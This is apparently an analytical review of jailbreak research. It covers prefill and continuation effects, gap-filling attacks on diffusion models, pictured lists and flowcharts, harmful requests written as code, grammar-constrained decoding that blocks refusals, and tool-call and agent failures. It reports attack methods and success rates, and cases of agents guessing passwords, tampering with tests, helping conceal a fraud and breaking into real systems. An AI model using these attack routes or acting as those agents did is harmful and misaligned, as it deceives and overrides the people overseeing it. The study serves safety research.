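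Deng and colleagues found a similar opposition in attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They silenced individual heads and observed how the attack success rate changed. On one set of requests, the attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 16% of the time. This rate rose to 64% when they multiplied the output of three "continuation heads" by five, and fell to 4% when they did the same to three "safety heads" instead.

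The experiment does not fully support the names given to the heads. A head counted as a continuation head if silencing it made the attack less successful, regardless of its effect on ordinary text. The experiment shows that some parts of the model make harmful answers more likely and other, separable parts make them less likely. It does not show that the parts that make harmful answers more likely are the ones that continue sentences in general.

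### One answer traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, produced a single answer. They gave it a puzzle that concealed the word "bomb" and asked how to make one. Haiku solved the puzzle, wrote one sentence of basic instructions, then began the next sentence with "However" and refused. The model had written the unfinished sentence itself, but the trace shows what can delay a refusal until a sentence ends.

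The researchers built a substitute for part of the model using 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They used it to graph which features had influenced each word, then tested the graph by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model.

According to the graph, Haiku assembled the concealed word letter by letter without first representing the whole word, so it had nothing to refuse yet. After it wrote the word, features for harmful requests were still only weakly active. Haiku represented the subject as a bomb, but apparently had not connected it with the request for instructions. To test this, the researchers strengthened a feature for making a bomb at that point, to ten times the level it reached later in the answer. Haiku could then refuse immediately. Strengthening features for bombs in general never raised the probability of a refusal above 6%.

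Haiku then opened its sentence with a phrase that restated the request. At that point, its features for making a bomb were about 80% as active as when a user asked the question directly, but it had only about a 5% chance of starting a refusal. One word later, it still backed out in about 30% of continuations, for example by mentioning ingredients in general and declining to name them. After it had named the first ingredient, it was very likely to keep listing until the sentence or clause ended.

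At the full stop, features that mark a new sentence combined with features for harmful requests to make "However" likely. The researchers tested this by setting the new-sentence features to zero. When they held the model's attention patterns fixed, "However" mostly disappeared and Haiku refused directly. When they let attention change, Haiku carried on with the instructions. The new-sentence features seem to matter for refusal, but mainly through attention, which the graph does not explain. In another test, an answer written without punctuation continued past the point where Haiku had previously refused.

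Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that once a sentence has begun, many features "pressure" the model to finish it coherently, even when it detects that it should refuse. The technical paper makes a weaker claim, that the word probabilities are "broadly consistent" with this idea. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes. One prompt on one old model would be weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing alongside the late refusals that Kim and colleagues found across many questions in other models.

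If coherence leads a model to finish a harmful sentence, it should also lead a model to finish a refusal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, describes such a case. A user asked how to detect a bomb, with the word "bomb" spelled out letter by letter, and Haiku replied that it does not give advice about creating explosives. The graph suggested that Haiku had begun to refuse and that the sentence then needed something objectionable to complete it. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, the same sentence ended with bomb detection, which the user had asked about. It remained unclear why Haiku began to refuse. Still, this is good evidence that the tendency to finish a sentence once begun is not specific to harmful text.

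### Blanks with text on both sides

A form or table often has blanks in the middle, with fixed text after them as well as before. Diffusion language models are the clearest case to study, because filling such blanks is what they learned to do in training. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, describe the usual procedure. The training software takes a text of L tokens and picks a number λ at random between 0 and 1. It replaces each token with a mask with probability λ, and the model learns to restore the originals by minimising

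−(1/λ) × Σ log q(x_i | x_λ)

The sum runs over the masked positions. Here x_i is the original token at position i, x_λ is the partly masked text, and q is the probability the model gives the original token. Dividing by λ keeps heavily masked texts from dominating training.

A new answer starts as nothing but masks. To complete a document with gaps, the software puts masks only in the gaps and keeps the rest fixed. Each missing token then depends on the text on both sides:

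q(x_i | text before the gap, text after the gap, tokens already filled in)

The text after the gap can strongly constrain what fills it. If that text refers back to something the gap should contain, the document wouldn't make sense with a refusal there.

*The Devil Behind the Mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, July 2025) reported that asking diffusion language models to fill gaps between fixed pieces of text defeats their refusal training. Three of the four models tested almost never gave harmful answers to plain requests from one standard test set. When the harmful content belonged in the gaps, all four supplied it for most of the requests, even though the prompts didn't hide their harmful purpose.

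Jeung and colleagues later ran the same attack and compared it with a prefill. The figures are attack success rates:

| Model | Plain request | Opening of the answer fixed | Text fixed around gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 14.6% | 69.6% | 82.9% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 12.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Dream | 0.2% | 64.0% | 84.4% |

A fixed opening accounts for most of the increase, and surrounding the gaps with text adds 13 to 20 percentage points. The two attacks also differ in how much text they supply and what it contains, so the extra increase may not come from having text on both sides.

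Wen and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the model must fit each gap to surrounding text it cannot change, which leaves no natural place for a refusal. Second, the model fills many positions at once, so there is less chance to stop a harmful answer partway through than with a model that writes from left to right. The second explanation is weaker, because left-to-right models also tend to carry on once a harmful answer has begun, and stopping them partway often depends on separate software that checks the output.

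Another likely reason is that diffusion models form refusals in the early passes. Jeung and colleagues adapted Qi and colleagues' measure to compare the predictions of trained and base models as they filled in harmful answers to 150 requests. The predictions differed strongly at first but quickly became similar, whether the models filled positions from left to right, in random order or by confidence. A mostly written document is like an answer after many passes, when refusal training has little influence left. Attacks succeeded much less often when Jeung and colleagues trained models to put an end-of-text token in harmful gaps, which lets the models decline without writing a sentence.

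The size of a blank may also matter. In one example from Wen and colleagues, LLaDA-1.5 refused a sensitive request when it had room for only a short answer, but gave harmful content when it had room for a longer one. A diffusion model has a set number of positions to fill, and a stock refusal fills only a few of them.

These results don't carry over directly to chatbots that write from left to right, because a pasted form is part of the request and the chatbot can still begin its reply with a refusal.

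### Pictured lists and flowcharts

Models that accept images can also receive an unfinished document as a picture. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) gave six open-weight models pictures of numbered lists with harmful headings and empty items, along with a harmless text message asking for the items. On average, the models gave prohibited answers to 82.5% of 500 questions, compared with 44.8% when the questions were plain text.

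That comparison changes two things at once, the picture and the unfinished list. A smaller test with 50 questions and three models partly separates them:

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, as text | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| The empty list, as text, with a request to fill it in | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| The question, as a picture | 0% | 26% | 4% |
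| The empty list, as a picture, with a request to fill it in | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Putting the question in a picture alone barely changed the rate or lowered it, which is some evidence against a simple version of the coverage view. Turning the question into a list to be filled in raised the rate for two of the models even in plain text, as the continuation view predicts. The list and the picture together had by far the largest effect. Gong and colleagues emphasize the picture and conclude that safety training on text had not carried over to images.

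CogVLM's 0% is not a sign of safety, because the model handled text-only requests badly and often replied that the image contained no relevant information. The request to fill in the list was also worded differently from the request to answer a pictured question, so the unfinished list may not account for the whole difference between the last two rows.

Developers seem to have dealt with the original version fairly quickly. *FC-Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested lists shown as images on newer models, using 50 harmful requests. The lists worked for none of the requests on GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for only one on GPT-4o, but they still worked for well over half on one open-weight model.

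Zhang and colleagues had more success with flowcharts. They drew the outline of a harmful procedure as a chart and asked models for more detail. Gemini 1.5 and three open-weight models complied with most requests, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied much less often, though all of these models are now old.

Two of the flowchart comparisons fit the coverage view better than the continuation view. The same steps given as text led to far fewer harmful answers, so the picture mattered a great deal. And on three of the four vulnerable models, a chart with a single step worked nearly as well as a full one, though a longer start should have helped more if models were mainly continuing what had been started. However, the charts weren't strictly unfinished, since their boxes already contained short descriptions.

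### Endings that made models safer

In Kim and colleagues' main tests, methodological and structural endings raised the rate of harmful answers most, but hypothetical and corrective endings brought it below the rate for complete questions. This drop is the opposite of what the continuation view predicts, so a question being unfinished can't be the whole cause of harmful answers.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a hypothetical ending distances the model from the act, and that a corrective one prompts it to reconsider what came before. They also propose that, in general, an ending is more dangerous when a refusal would fit badly after it. This refines the continuation view sensibly, since a sentence that begins by correcting something can easily turn into an objection, while the opening of a numbered step is normally followed by the rest of the step. But they did not measure how well a refusal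 fits after each ending, so the rule explains the ranking only after the fact.

The coverage view can also explain why the two endings are safer, since they resemble attacks that developers have had good reason to train against. To get around refusals, people have long used hypothetical scenarios and claims that earlier instructions were mistaken.

The ranking also varies between models. On GPT-3.5, the average harmfulness score was highest for methodological endings and lowest for hypothetical and corrective ones, much as on the open-weight models. On GPT-4o, structural endings had the lowest score of all nine, although they were among the most dangerous on the open-weight models. Scores on GPT-4o were at most 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1, so small differences there may mean little.

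Base models, which have had no refusal training, could help decide between the two explanations. A researcher could measure how likely a base model is to continue each ending with an objection or a change of subject, then use the results to predict which endings are dangerous in the chat version. If the predictions failed for exactly the endings that resemble familiar attacks, refusal training would be the better explanation.

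## The view that refusal was learned in prose and does not carry over

The coverage view starts from the observation that developers teach refusal mostly with examples of conversations in ordinary prose. A request written as program code looks nothing like these examples, and neither does one whose answer has to fit a schema (a fixed set of named fields).

Code is a strong example of the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described in 2023. Developers work hard to improve their models' coding, and that ability grows whether or not the safety examples include refusals in code. If this is the whole explanation, half-finished documents are dangerous only because so many of them are code, tables and forms, and a model should still refuse to complete a harmful sentence in prose.

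Developers seldom publish their safety examples, so researchers mostly infer from models' behaviour what those examples leave out. Refusal could fail to carry over in two ways. A model might not recognise a request in code as something to refuse. Or it might recognise the request but have learned to decline only in prose, which doesn't work when the answer has to be code. Studies that rewrite the request as code mainly test recognition, while studies that force the answer to be code test whether the model can decline without prose.

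### Harmful requests rewritten as code

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *CodeAttack*, rewrote 520 harmful requests as code for a model to complete. They tested three versions, each less like prose than the one before, on eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On average, the three versions drew harmful answers 51%, 68% and 78% of the time. Every model gave harmful answers at least 80% of the time to the version that worked best on it.

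The coverage view predicts this rise, but not every model showed it. Between the second and third versions, the rate rose steeply for Claude 2 and both GPT-4 models and fell for the other five. Ren and colleagues think the weaker models misread the least prose-like requests. That fits mismatched generalization, since a model can only give a harmful answer to a request it understands.

Ren and colleagues suspected that models learn a bias towards completing code when they train on it, which is closer to the continuation view. They tested this by adding unrelated harmless code to 50 of the requests. The success rate rose from 32% to 42% on one version of GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% on Claude 2. But the extra code also made the requests look even less like the safety examples, so the coverage view explains the rise equally well. The whole study has this problem, because its requests were both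 unfinished and in an unfamiliar format.

The original attack has since become much less effective. *CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested it on eight newer models, and it succeeded only 28% of the time on average. The researchers also had another model write new code-completion prompts and revise them after each failure. These prompts succeeded for 96% of 50 harmful requests on average, and for at least 90% on every model. Six of the models were commercial, including Claude Sonnet 4 and the chat version of GPT-5, and two were open-weight Llama models. None was among the leading models by the time the results came out in September 2026.

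The 96% figure allows up to five tries at each request. The first try alone succeeded 75.5% of the time, far above the 28% for the older attack. Developers may have trained their models to resist the published attack without that training extending to other harmful requests in code. The coverage view predicts this kind of patchy protection. Repeated tries alone can't explain the high rate, because PAIR, an older method in which a model rewrites requests in prose, succeeded only 34% of the time with the same attacking model and number of tries.

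Evidence on programming languages is mixed. Ren and colleagues found that switching from Python to Go, which is rarer in training data, raised the attack success rate on Claude 2 from 24% to 74%. Liang and colleagues compared Python, Julia, Go and Java on one Llama model and got success rates of 96% to 98% with all four. Rates this high could hide a difference between the languages, but Python needed the fewest tries, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues' result would suggest.

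The requests in *CodeMimicry* mixed code with explanatory English. When a filter removed the explanatory English, the success rate on three models fell from between 90% and 98% to between 20% and 26%. The drop suggests that much of the harmful meaning reached the models in English, the language in which they had learned to refuse. It does not show that code alone is harmless, because the filter may have deleted much of the request itself. The wording of the accompanying instruction also made a large difference, so an unfamiliar format can't be the only reason the models complied.

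### Where these requests lie inside a model

Liang and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. They used 50 code requests that had produced harmful answers, 50 that the model had refused, and 50 pieces of harmless code. For each one, they recorded the model's activations at the last token of the request. They then calculated the average activations μ for each group and defined a refusal direction r at each layer:

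r = (μ_refused − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_refused − μ_harmless‖

The double bars mean the length of the difference, so r has length 1. A group's score is μ · r, which measures how far its average lies along this direction. From about the middle layers onwards, the refused requests formed a separate cluster with increasingly positive scores. The harmful requests that succeeded scored close to harmless code.

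The researchers then changed the activations while the model was answering. Pushing them from the successful group towards the refused group made the model refuse more of the requests it had answered. The effect was strongest near the middle layer. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern of scores and responded similarly to the changes.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the successful requests fall outside the region that refusal training covers. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the method is partly circular. The direction separates requests the model refused from code it did not refuse, and the successful requests are by definition ones it did not refuse. A request that the model recognised as harmful but answered anyway might therefore get the same low score.

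The model refused some harmful requests that were written as code and produced by the same method as the successful ones. It had therefore learned to refuse at least some requests in this format. A more defensible version of the coverage view is that refusal extends unevenly into code and leaves some requests uncovered.

### How a grammar rules out refusal

Rewriting a request as code leaves the model free to reply in prose. Grammar-constrained decoding takes that freedom away. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts are valid, such as which strings of characters are valid Python programs. At each step, a program called a parser reads the answer so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text:

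V_G(y_<t) = { v : y_<t followed by v can still grow into a text that grammar G accepts }

The software sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is called masking. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again:

P_G(y_t | x, y_<t) = P(y_t | x, y_<t) / Σ P(v | x, y_<t) if y_t is in V_G, and 0 otherwise

The sum runs over the tokens v in V_G. The request and the model's parameters stay the same throughout.

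Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model refuses a request for harmful code 97% of the time. Otherwise it writes harmless code 1% of the time and harmful code 2% of the time. Once prose is impossible, only 0.03 of the probability remains, and the software divides by that:

| Answer | Free to write anything | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in prose | 0.97 | 0 |
| Harmless code | 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.03 = 1/3 |
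| Harmful code | 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.03 = 2/3 |

Under the grammar, harmful code goes from one answer in fifty to two in three, although the model hasn't changed. The result depends entirely on how the 3% of answers that weren't refusals were split between harmful and harmless code. If the model had written harmless code 2.9% of the time and harmful code 0.1%, its refusal rate would still have been 97%, but about 97% of its answers under the grammar would be harmless. We can't tell these two models apart by their refusal rates in ordinary conversation.

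Masking also changes a model's output distribution most where refusal training has worked best. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that the change is large when the model gave valid tokens little probability. If the valid tokens had total probability α, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one is log(1/α). That is about 3.5 in the example above, but only 0.1 for a harmless request where 90% of the probability was already on valid code.

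For simplicity, the example treats each whole answer as a single choice, but real software masks one token at a time. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *The Parser Already Knows*. Suppose a model writes five digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a grammar accepts only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. If the software kept the model's relative probabilities among valid strings, 00000 would appear one time in 17. With masking it appears half the time, because both first digits are valid and the grammar allows only zeros after a first 0.

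A grammar that restricts a model's output to valid Python could allow the first word of the refusal "I can't help", because "I" is a valid variable name, and then block the next word. The model would have to continue with a program that begins with a variable called I. Whether that program would be harmful is hard to predict from how the model behaves when it can write freely.

### What an ordinary code grammar does to ten models

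Grammar-constrained decoding was once a tool for people who ran their own models. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that it did not work with services such as OpenAI's, which did not give users the full distribution over tokens. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) report in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that OpenAI and other companies offered it as a feature by June 2026. They sent 502 requests for malicious code to ten models, with and without an ordinary Python grammar. The requests were in plain prose, so the models could recognise them as malicious.

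The table shows average attack success rates over the two sets of requests:

| Model | No grammar | Code grammar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 84% |
| Average of five models run locally | 55% | 82% |
| Average of five models used through a service | 22% | 67% |

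Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B complied with most of the requests anyway, so their results are weak evidence about refusal. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 are better tests because they usually avoided harmful answers when they could write freely. When they could not, their rates of harmful answers rose by 52 and 63 percentage points, respectively.

Some of the additional code probably would not have worked. The judge also assessed whether each program would do what the request asked. By this stricter standard, the average rose from 37% to 55% for the local models and from 11% to 37% for the others. People who checked 100 of the answers agreed with the judge 85% of the time on this question and 87% of the time on whether an answer was harmful.

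GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had the lowest attack success rates under the grammar, partly because they often responded with a program that did nothing. Declining in code this way counts against the strict claim that models can decline only in prose. But when Zhang and colleagues changed the grammar to exclude such programs, the attack success rate against GPT-5 on one set of requests rose from 55% to 70%.

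### Whether a blocked refusal counts as a failure

It may seem unfair to blame a model for writing harmful code when the software has blocked its most likely answer. In the invented example, the model gave refusals a 97% probability and completed the task only because the software blocked them. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), which tested multiple-choice questions whose options were all unsafe, likewise suggests that a system can weaken refusal by offering no valid way to refuse.

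This objection is right that a high success rate under a grammar is not evidence that models are inclined to continue a text that has already been started, or that pressure to finish a task outweighs their refusal training. The increase could come entirely from the masking.

However, a code grammar allows far more responses than a multiple-choice question. Python accepts programs that do nothing, programs unrelated to the request, and comments in English, any of which a model could use to avoid harm. The experiment therefore shows a model's second choice after refusing in prose, and for most of the models tested this was usually harmful code. This is unsurprising if developers rewarded refusing in prose above complying and never had a reason to rank harmless code above harmful code. Without training to prefer harmless code, the requested program is a much more natural response than an unrelated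 one.

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by giving three models additional refusal training. In each training example, the preferred answer was a refusal in prose and the rejected answer was harmful code. The table shows average attack success rates before and after:

| Model | No grammar | Code grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28% → 5% | 83% → 77% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% → 10% | 67% → 47% |
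| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% → 34% | 84% → 46% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusals learned in prose do not protect a model when it cannot answer in prose. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fit this conclusion almost perfectly, but those for Qwen2.5-7B do not, because its rate fell by about 38 points in both conditions. The training used harmful code as the rejected answer, so besides teaching refusal in prose, it may have made harmful code less likely relative to harmless code. Zhang and colleagues' own method, CodeShield, also trains models to prefer harmless code to harmful code, and it brought the rates under the grammar below 10%.

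The objection changes what the experiment measures, but the experiment is still relevant. A model's refusals in conversation are poor evidence of what it will write when it can't refuse in words, and how poor depends on the model.

### Tool calls, where the model can still refuse

Tool calls don't block refusals. A tool call is a short structured message, containing a function's name and values for its fields, that lets a model act, for example by sending money or looking up a medical record. The model can decline by making no call, and it can usually write a refusal as well. Tool calls also don't require an unfinished document, so researchers can use them to test the claim that refusal weakens outside ordinary conversation even when there is nothing to finish.

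Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matching versions of 384 harmful requests, with and without tools. Without tools, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the requests. Among the requests each model refused, the share that led to an unsafe call in the version with tools ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's figure is low partly because it rarely used tools, even for harmless requests. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so some of the difference may come from wording.

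In four of the five models, a signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available, as the coverage view predicts. But when Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its level in ordinary chat, they prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. This was mostly because the model stopped using tools, so the weaker signal explains only part of the failure.

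Adding simple safety reminders to the system prompt also helped, lowering the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Because a reminder does not change a model's parameters, Gemma must already have been able to avoid making most of these calls, and the presence of tools had made it less likely to do so.

Models sometimes refuse a request and act on it in the same exchange. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six commercial and open-weight models in February 2026, mostly with requests designed to get around refusals. Even with safety instructions in the system prompt, it found 219 cases in which a model attempted a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final message. Among exchanges that ended in a refusal, the share with such an attempt was 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.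 In most of the areas tested, any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden. Some models may therefore have looked at the data before deciding not to pass it on, which would be a milder failure than carrying out the whole request.

The best evidence that refusal can carry over from prose to tool calls comes from a training experiment. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained seven small open-weight models on 80 harmful requests answered with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests answered normally. None of the examples contained a tool call. They then gave the models new harmful requests and a tool for fetching a web page. Harmful calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo, and all three still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests.

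The results for the other four models were inconclusive. One also made fewer harmless calls, two stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, and fetching a page is a much less serious action than making a payment. Still, the three successes suggest that refusal learned in prose can carry over to actions a model never saw in its refusal training, though not reliably enough for a developer to assume that it will.

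## The view that pressure to finish a task outweighs refusal

In the harmless example from Wu and colleagues, the same recent model filled in the missing names both as a chatbot and as a coding agent, but it checked with the user as a chatbot and carried on unasked as an agent. The file and the gaps were the same, so neither a tendency to continue text nor an unfamiliar format explains the difference. The agent could run the program, which kept reporting an error while the placeholders remained. Wu and colleagues call this pull towards completion "task pressure". According to the task-pressure view, it can override refusal when the missing item is harmful.

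### How training could create the pressure

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. In a simple version, an attempt earns a reward r of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training then compares each attempt with the average reward r̄ for the same task:

A = r − r̄

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average for that task, and less likely if it is below. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of attempts at a task pass, and that passing earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. A passing attempt then scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and every other attempt scores −0.6. An agent that stops to ask a question gets the same −0.6 as one that declines on principle or one that writes broken code. Training makes stopping more likely only if developers also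 include tasks that reward it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a training fault of this kind. In a small share of computer-use tasks, the model reached a login screen but had no password, and training rewarded it for guessing common passwords and, in extreme cases, creating new access keys. Anthropic then tested its models on other computer-use tasks that had not shown this fault in training. Every production Claude model tried to guess or find credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tampered more seriously with the test system in about 20% of runs.

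A missing password is much like a missing name, and the models tried to supply it without permission. But every production model did this, so the test can't show how much the faulty tasks contributed. That would require a comparison with a model trained without those tasks.

### The definition of internal safety collapse

Wu and colleagues use the term "internal safety collapse" for cases where a model refuses a direct request for harmful text but generates it for a programming task. Their full definition also requires that the model infer from the program and its error messages that the task needs the text, and that task pressure lead it to put finishing ahead of safety.

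The definition includes a cause, task pressure, as well as a behaviour. Experiments can show that a model refuses in one setting and complies in another, but that doesn't by itself establish the cause. A model that had never learned to refuse inside data files would behave the same way.

Each test consists of a program, a checker that determines whether the task is complete, and a data file with gaps. The researchers designed the files so that only harmful content would satisfy the checker, which means the written instruction can be a plain request to complete the task. They built 53 of these tests around professional software in eight fields, including computational biology and media research.

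The main results come from only three of the workflows. All three produce ordinary text, so the researchers could use the same 100 harmful requests to compare them with 14 earlier attack methods. GPT-4o graded the content from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a failure.

They ran the three workflows in two settings. In the single-prompt setting, the model received all the files and an error message and wrote one reply, and no code ran. In the agent setting, it could open files, run the program and revise its work repeatedly. The table shows average failure rates. The column for the earlier method uses whichever of the 14 earlier methods had the highest average across the four models. The agent average is calculated from the paper's figures.

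| Model | Best earlier method | Single prompt | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 94% | 77% |
| Grok 4.1 | 52% | 97% | 74% |
| Average | 51% | 92% | 83% |

The difference is largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted all the earlier methods well. A second judge, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, gave similar rates for the workflows, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o's grading.

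One of the 14 earlier methods was Ren and colleagues' code-completion attack, which had an average success rate of about 6% on these four models. Evidently, presenting a request as unfinished code was not enough to make these models comply. But developers have had time to train against this attack, so its failure doesn't rule out the coverage view.

### Single prompts and working agents

If a working checker creates the pressure, models should fail more often as agents than when they only read about the checker. Two of the four models did, but only by about 4 and 2 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 failed less often as agents, by 17 and 22 points, so the average failure rate was lower for agents.

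Wu and colleagues suggest that a single prompt shows the harmful requirement immediately, which can trigger a refusal, while an agent discovers it gradually and then acts on its own conclusion. They base this on the written reasoning of one model, which sometimes recognised the harm and continued anyway. Their explanation could account for the small rise in Claude's rate, but not the large fall in Grok's. Grok and Gemini may have been worse at finishing the work as agents, which would lower their rates because an attempt that produces no usable content counts as safe.

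The single-prompt setting is also a poor control for task pressure. The prompt still included the checker and an error message, which indicated what would count as finished. A better control would keep the gap but remove everything that indicates an answer is required.

A test with a safety reminder supports the task-pressure view better. Wu and colleagues added an instruction to check whether a request was harmful and to refuse if it was. In the single-prompt setting, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate to 23%, although the other three models still failed 79% to 93% of the time. In the agent setting, the reminder had no visible effect, and Claude failed 92% of the time. They conclude that task pressure outweighed the reminder.

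Another explanation, from the coverage view, is that refusal training works less well when a model acts through software. The news site The Decoder quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as reporting misuse in computer-use tests that was "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions". Anthropic's explanation was that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in those settings. Claude might ignore a reminder for the same reason, without any special pressure to finish.

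When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 more room to reason in the single-prompt setting, its failure rate fell only from 97% to 89%, by a slightly looser standard that also counted a grade of 4 as a failure. The model reasoned mostly about how to finish the task and seldom about whether the content was appropriate. OpenAI's open-weight models had used their reasoning to refuse after a prefill, so reasoning seems to protect a model only if the model uses it to assess the request.

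### What models did instead of complying

To see what else models do, Wu and colleagues sampled 600 runs from each of five models and had another model sort them into six outcomes. Detailed harmful content was by far the most common outcome, and outright refusal was rare. Some answers contained harmful content too vague to be useful. The other three outcomes avoided the harm in different ways.

Some models completed the harmless parts and filled the harmful gap with something safe. One model that was supposed to write instructions for making a drug supplied a recipe for chocolate chip cookies. Others left the gap empty but explained how to fill it. A few proposed changing the checker to accept a safe alternative.

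The safe substitutes and altered checkers seldom lasted. When the checker rejected a harmless substitute, the model usually moved on to harmful content, a full refusal, or instructions in place of data. In one published agent run, GPT-5.2 first wrote an answer full of disclaimers and counter-arguments, which the checker also rejected. Feedback in these workflows therefore shows the model both that something is missing and that a cautious answer has failed.

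Gemini 3 Pro was especially likely to give instructions in place of data. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising the sensitive content and faking compliance. In the single-prompt setting, there may be a simpler explanation, which is that the model could not edit any files and so told the user how to do it. They also report that stricter checks pushed such models back towards detailed harmful content. This is close to a direct test of the task-pressure view, because the gap stays the same and only the demand to fill it becomes stronger. But they give no figures for the change, so its size and consistency are unclear.

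#### The connection with reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended work. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test or write the expected answer directly into the program. Internal safety collapse probably has a similar origin, since both behaviours let the agent pass a check. However, in internal safety collapse the agent does exactly what the check requires.

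Altering the checker is a kind of reward hacking, but in these workflows it was one of the safer things a model could do. In the main agent tests, the researchers made the program and checker read-only because agents had been changing tests to get a pass. The agent failure rates therefore describe models that could not pass by altering either one. The models could still refuse, so this restriction is milder than a grammar that blocks refusals.

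Training a model not to tamper with tests, without also teaching it when to stop, may make it more likely to produce the harmful output that a test requires. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the possibility is a reason to measure refusal and cheating together. Developers still have good reasons to stop models from cheating. Anthropic estimates that Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of training runs on a large group of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts to cheat were much more common, at roughly 20% to 28% of runs on another set of tasks.

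### Harmful tasks already under way

An agent may be halfway through a harmful task before it reaches the point where it should refuse. Anthropic tests for something similar by inserting harmful turns, written as if by the model, into a conversation and scoring what the model does next. It calls the result "full-turn prefill susceptibility". The inserted turns are complete, so the model begins a new turn, whereas with an ordinary prefill it continues an unfinished one.

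Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Claude Opus 5 but less so than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. In June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Sonnet 5 was slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 in this respect, so newer models have not been consistently safer. Some of the tests on Mythos 5.1 also inserted text into the model's reasoning, which customers can't do. The scores fit both the continuation view and the task-pressure view, because a model might be continuing either the inserted text or the task it describes.

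#### A fraud that one model helped to cover up

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case where the harm built up over several requests. GPT-5.5 played an agent on the laptop of a man closing his company. He asked it to tell 11 investors that $180,000 remained to be shared out. The files showed a $35,000 payment to the founder and included a lawyer's instruction not to send any notice until she had approved the figure.

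GPT-5.5 sent the notices. When an investor questioned the figure, it drafted a reply that left out the payment, and later removed the payment from the accounts at the founder's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting to suggest the board had approved the payment.

This could be momentum, with each completed step making the next one easier. But forging a board decision is also more blatant than the earlier requests, and GPT-5.5 never stated that it was helping with a fraud, so it may have refused at the first step it recognised as clearly wrong. In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice at all, so its willingness to help at the start also varied between runs.

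Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted those scenarios to the models they were testing. They warn against treating the resulting failure rates as general. The case shows that an agent can help with several stages of a harmful task before refusing, but not how often this happens.

#### Agents that kept attacking real systems

The most serious examples of persistence come from four incidents that Anthropic assessed in 2026. Claude models in hacking exercises were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real systems. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used login details from one of those systems to reach a security company's database.

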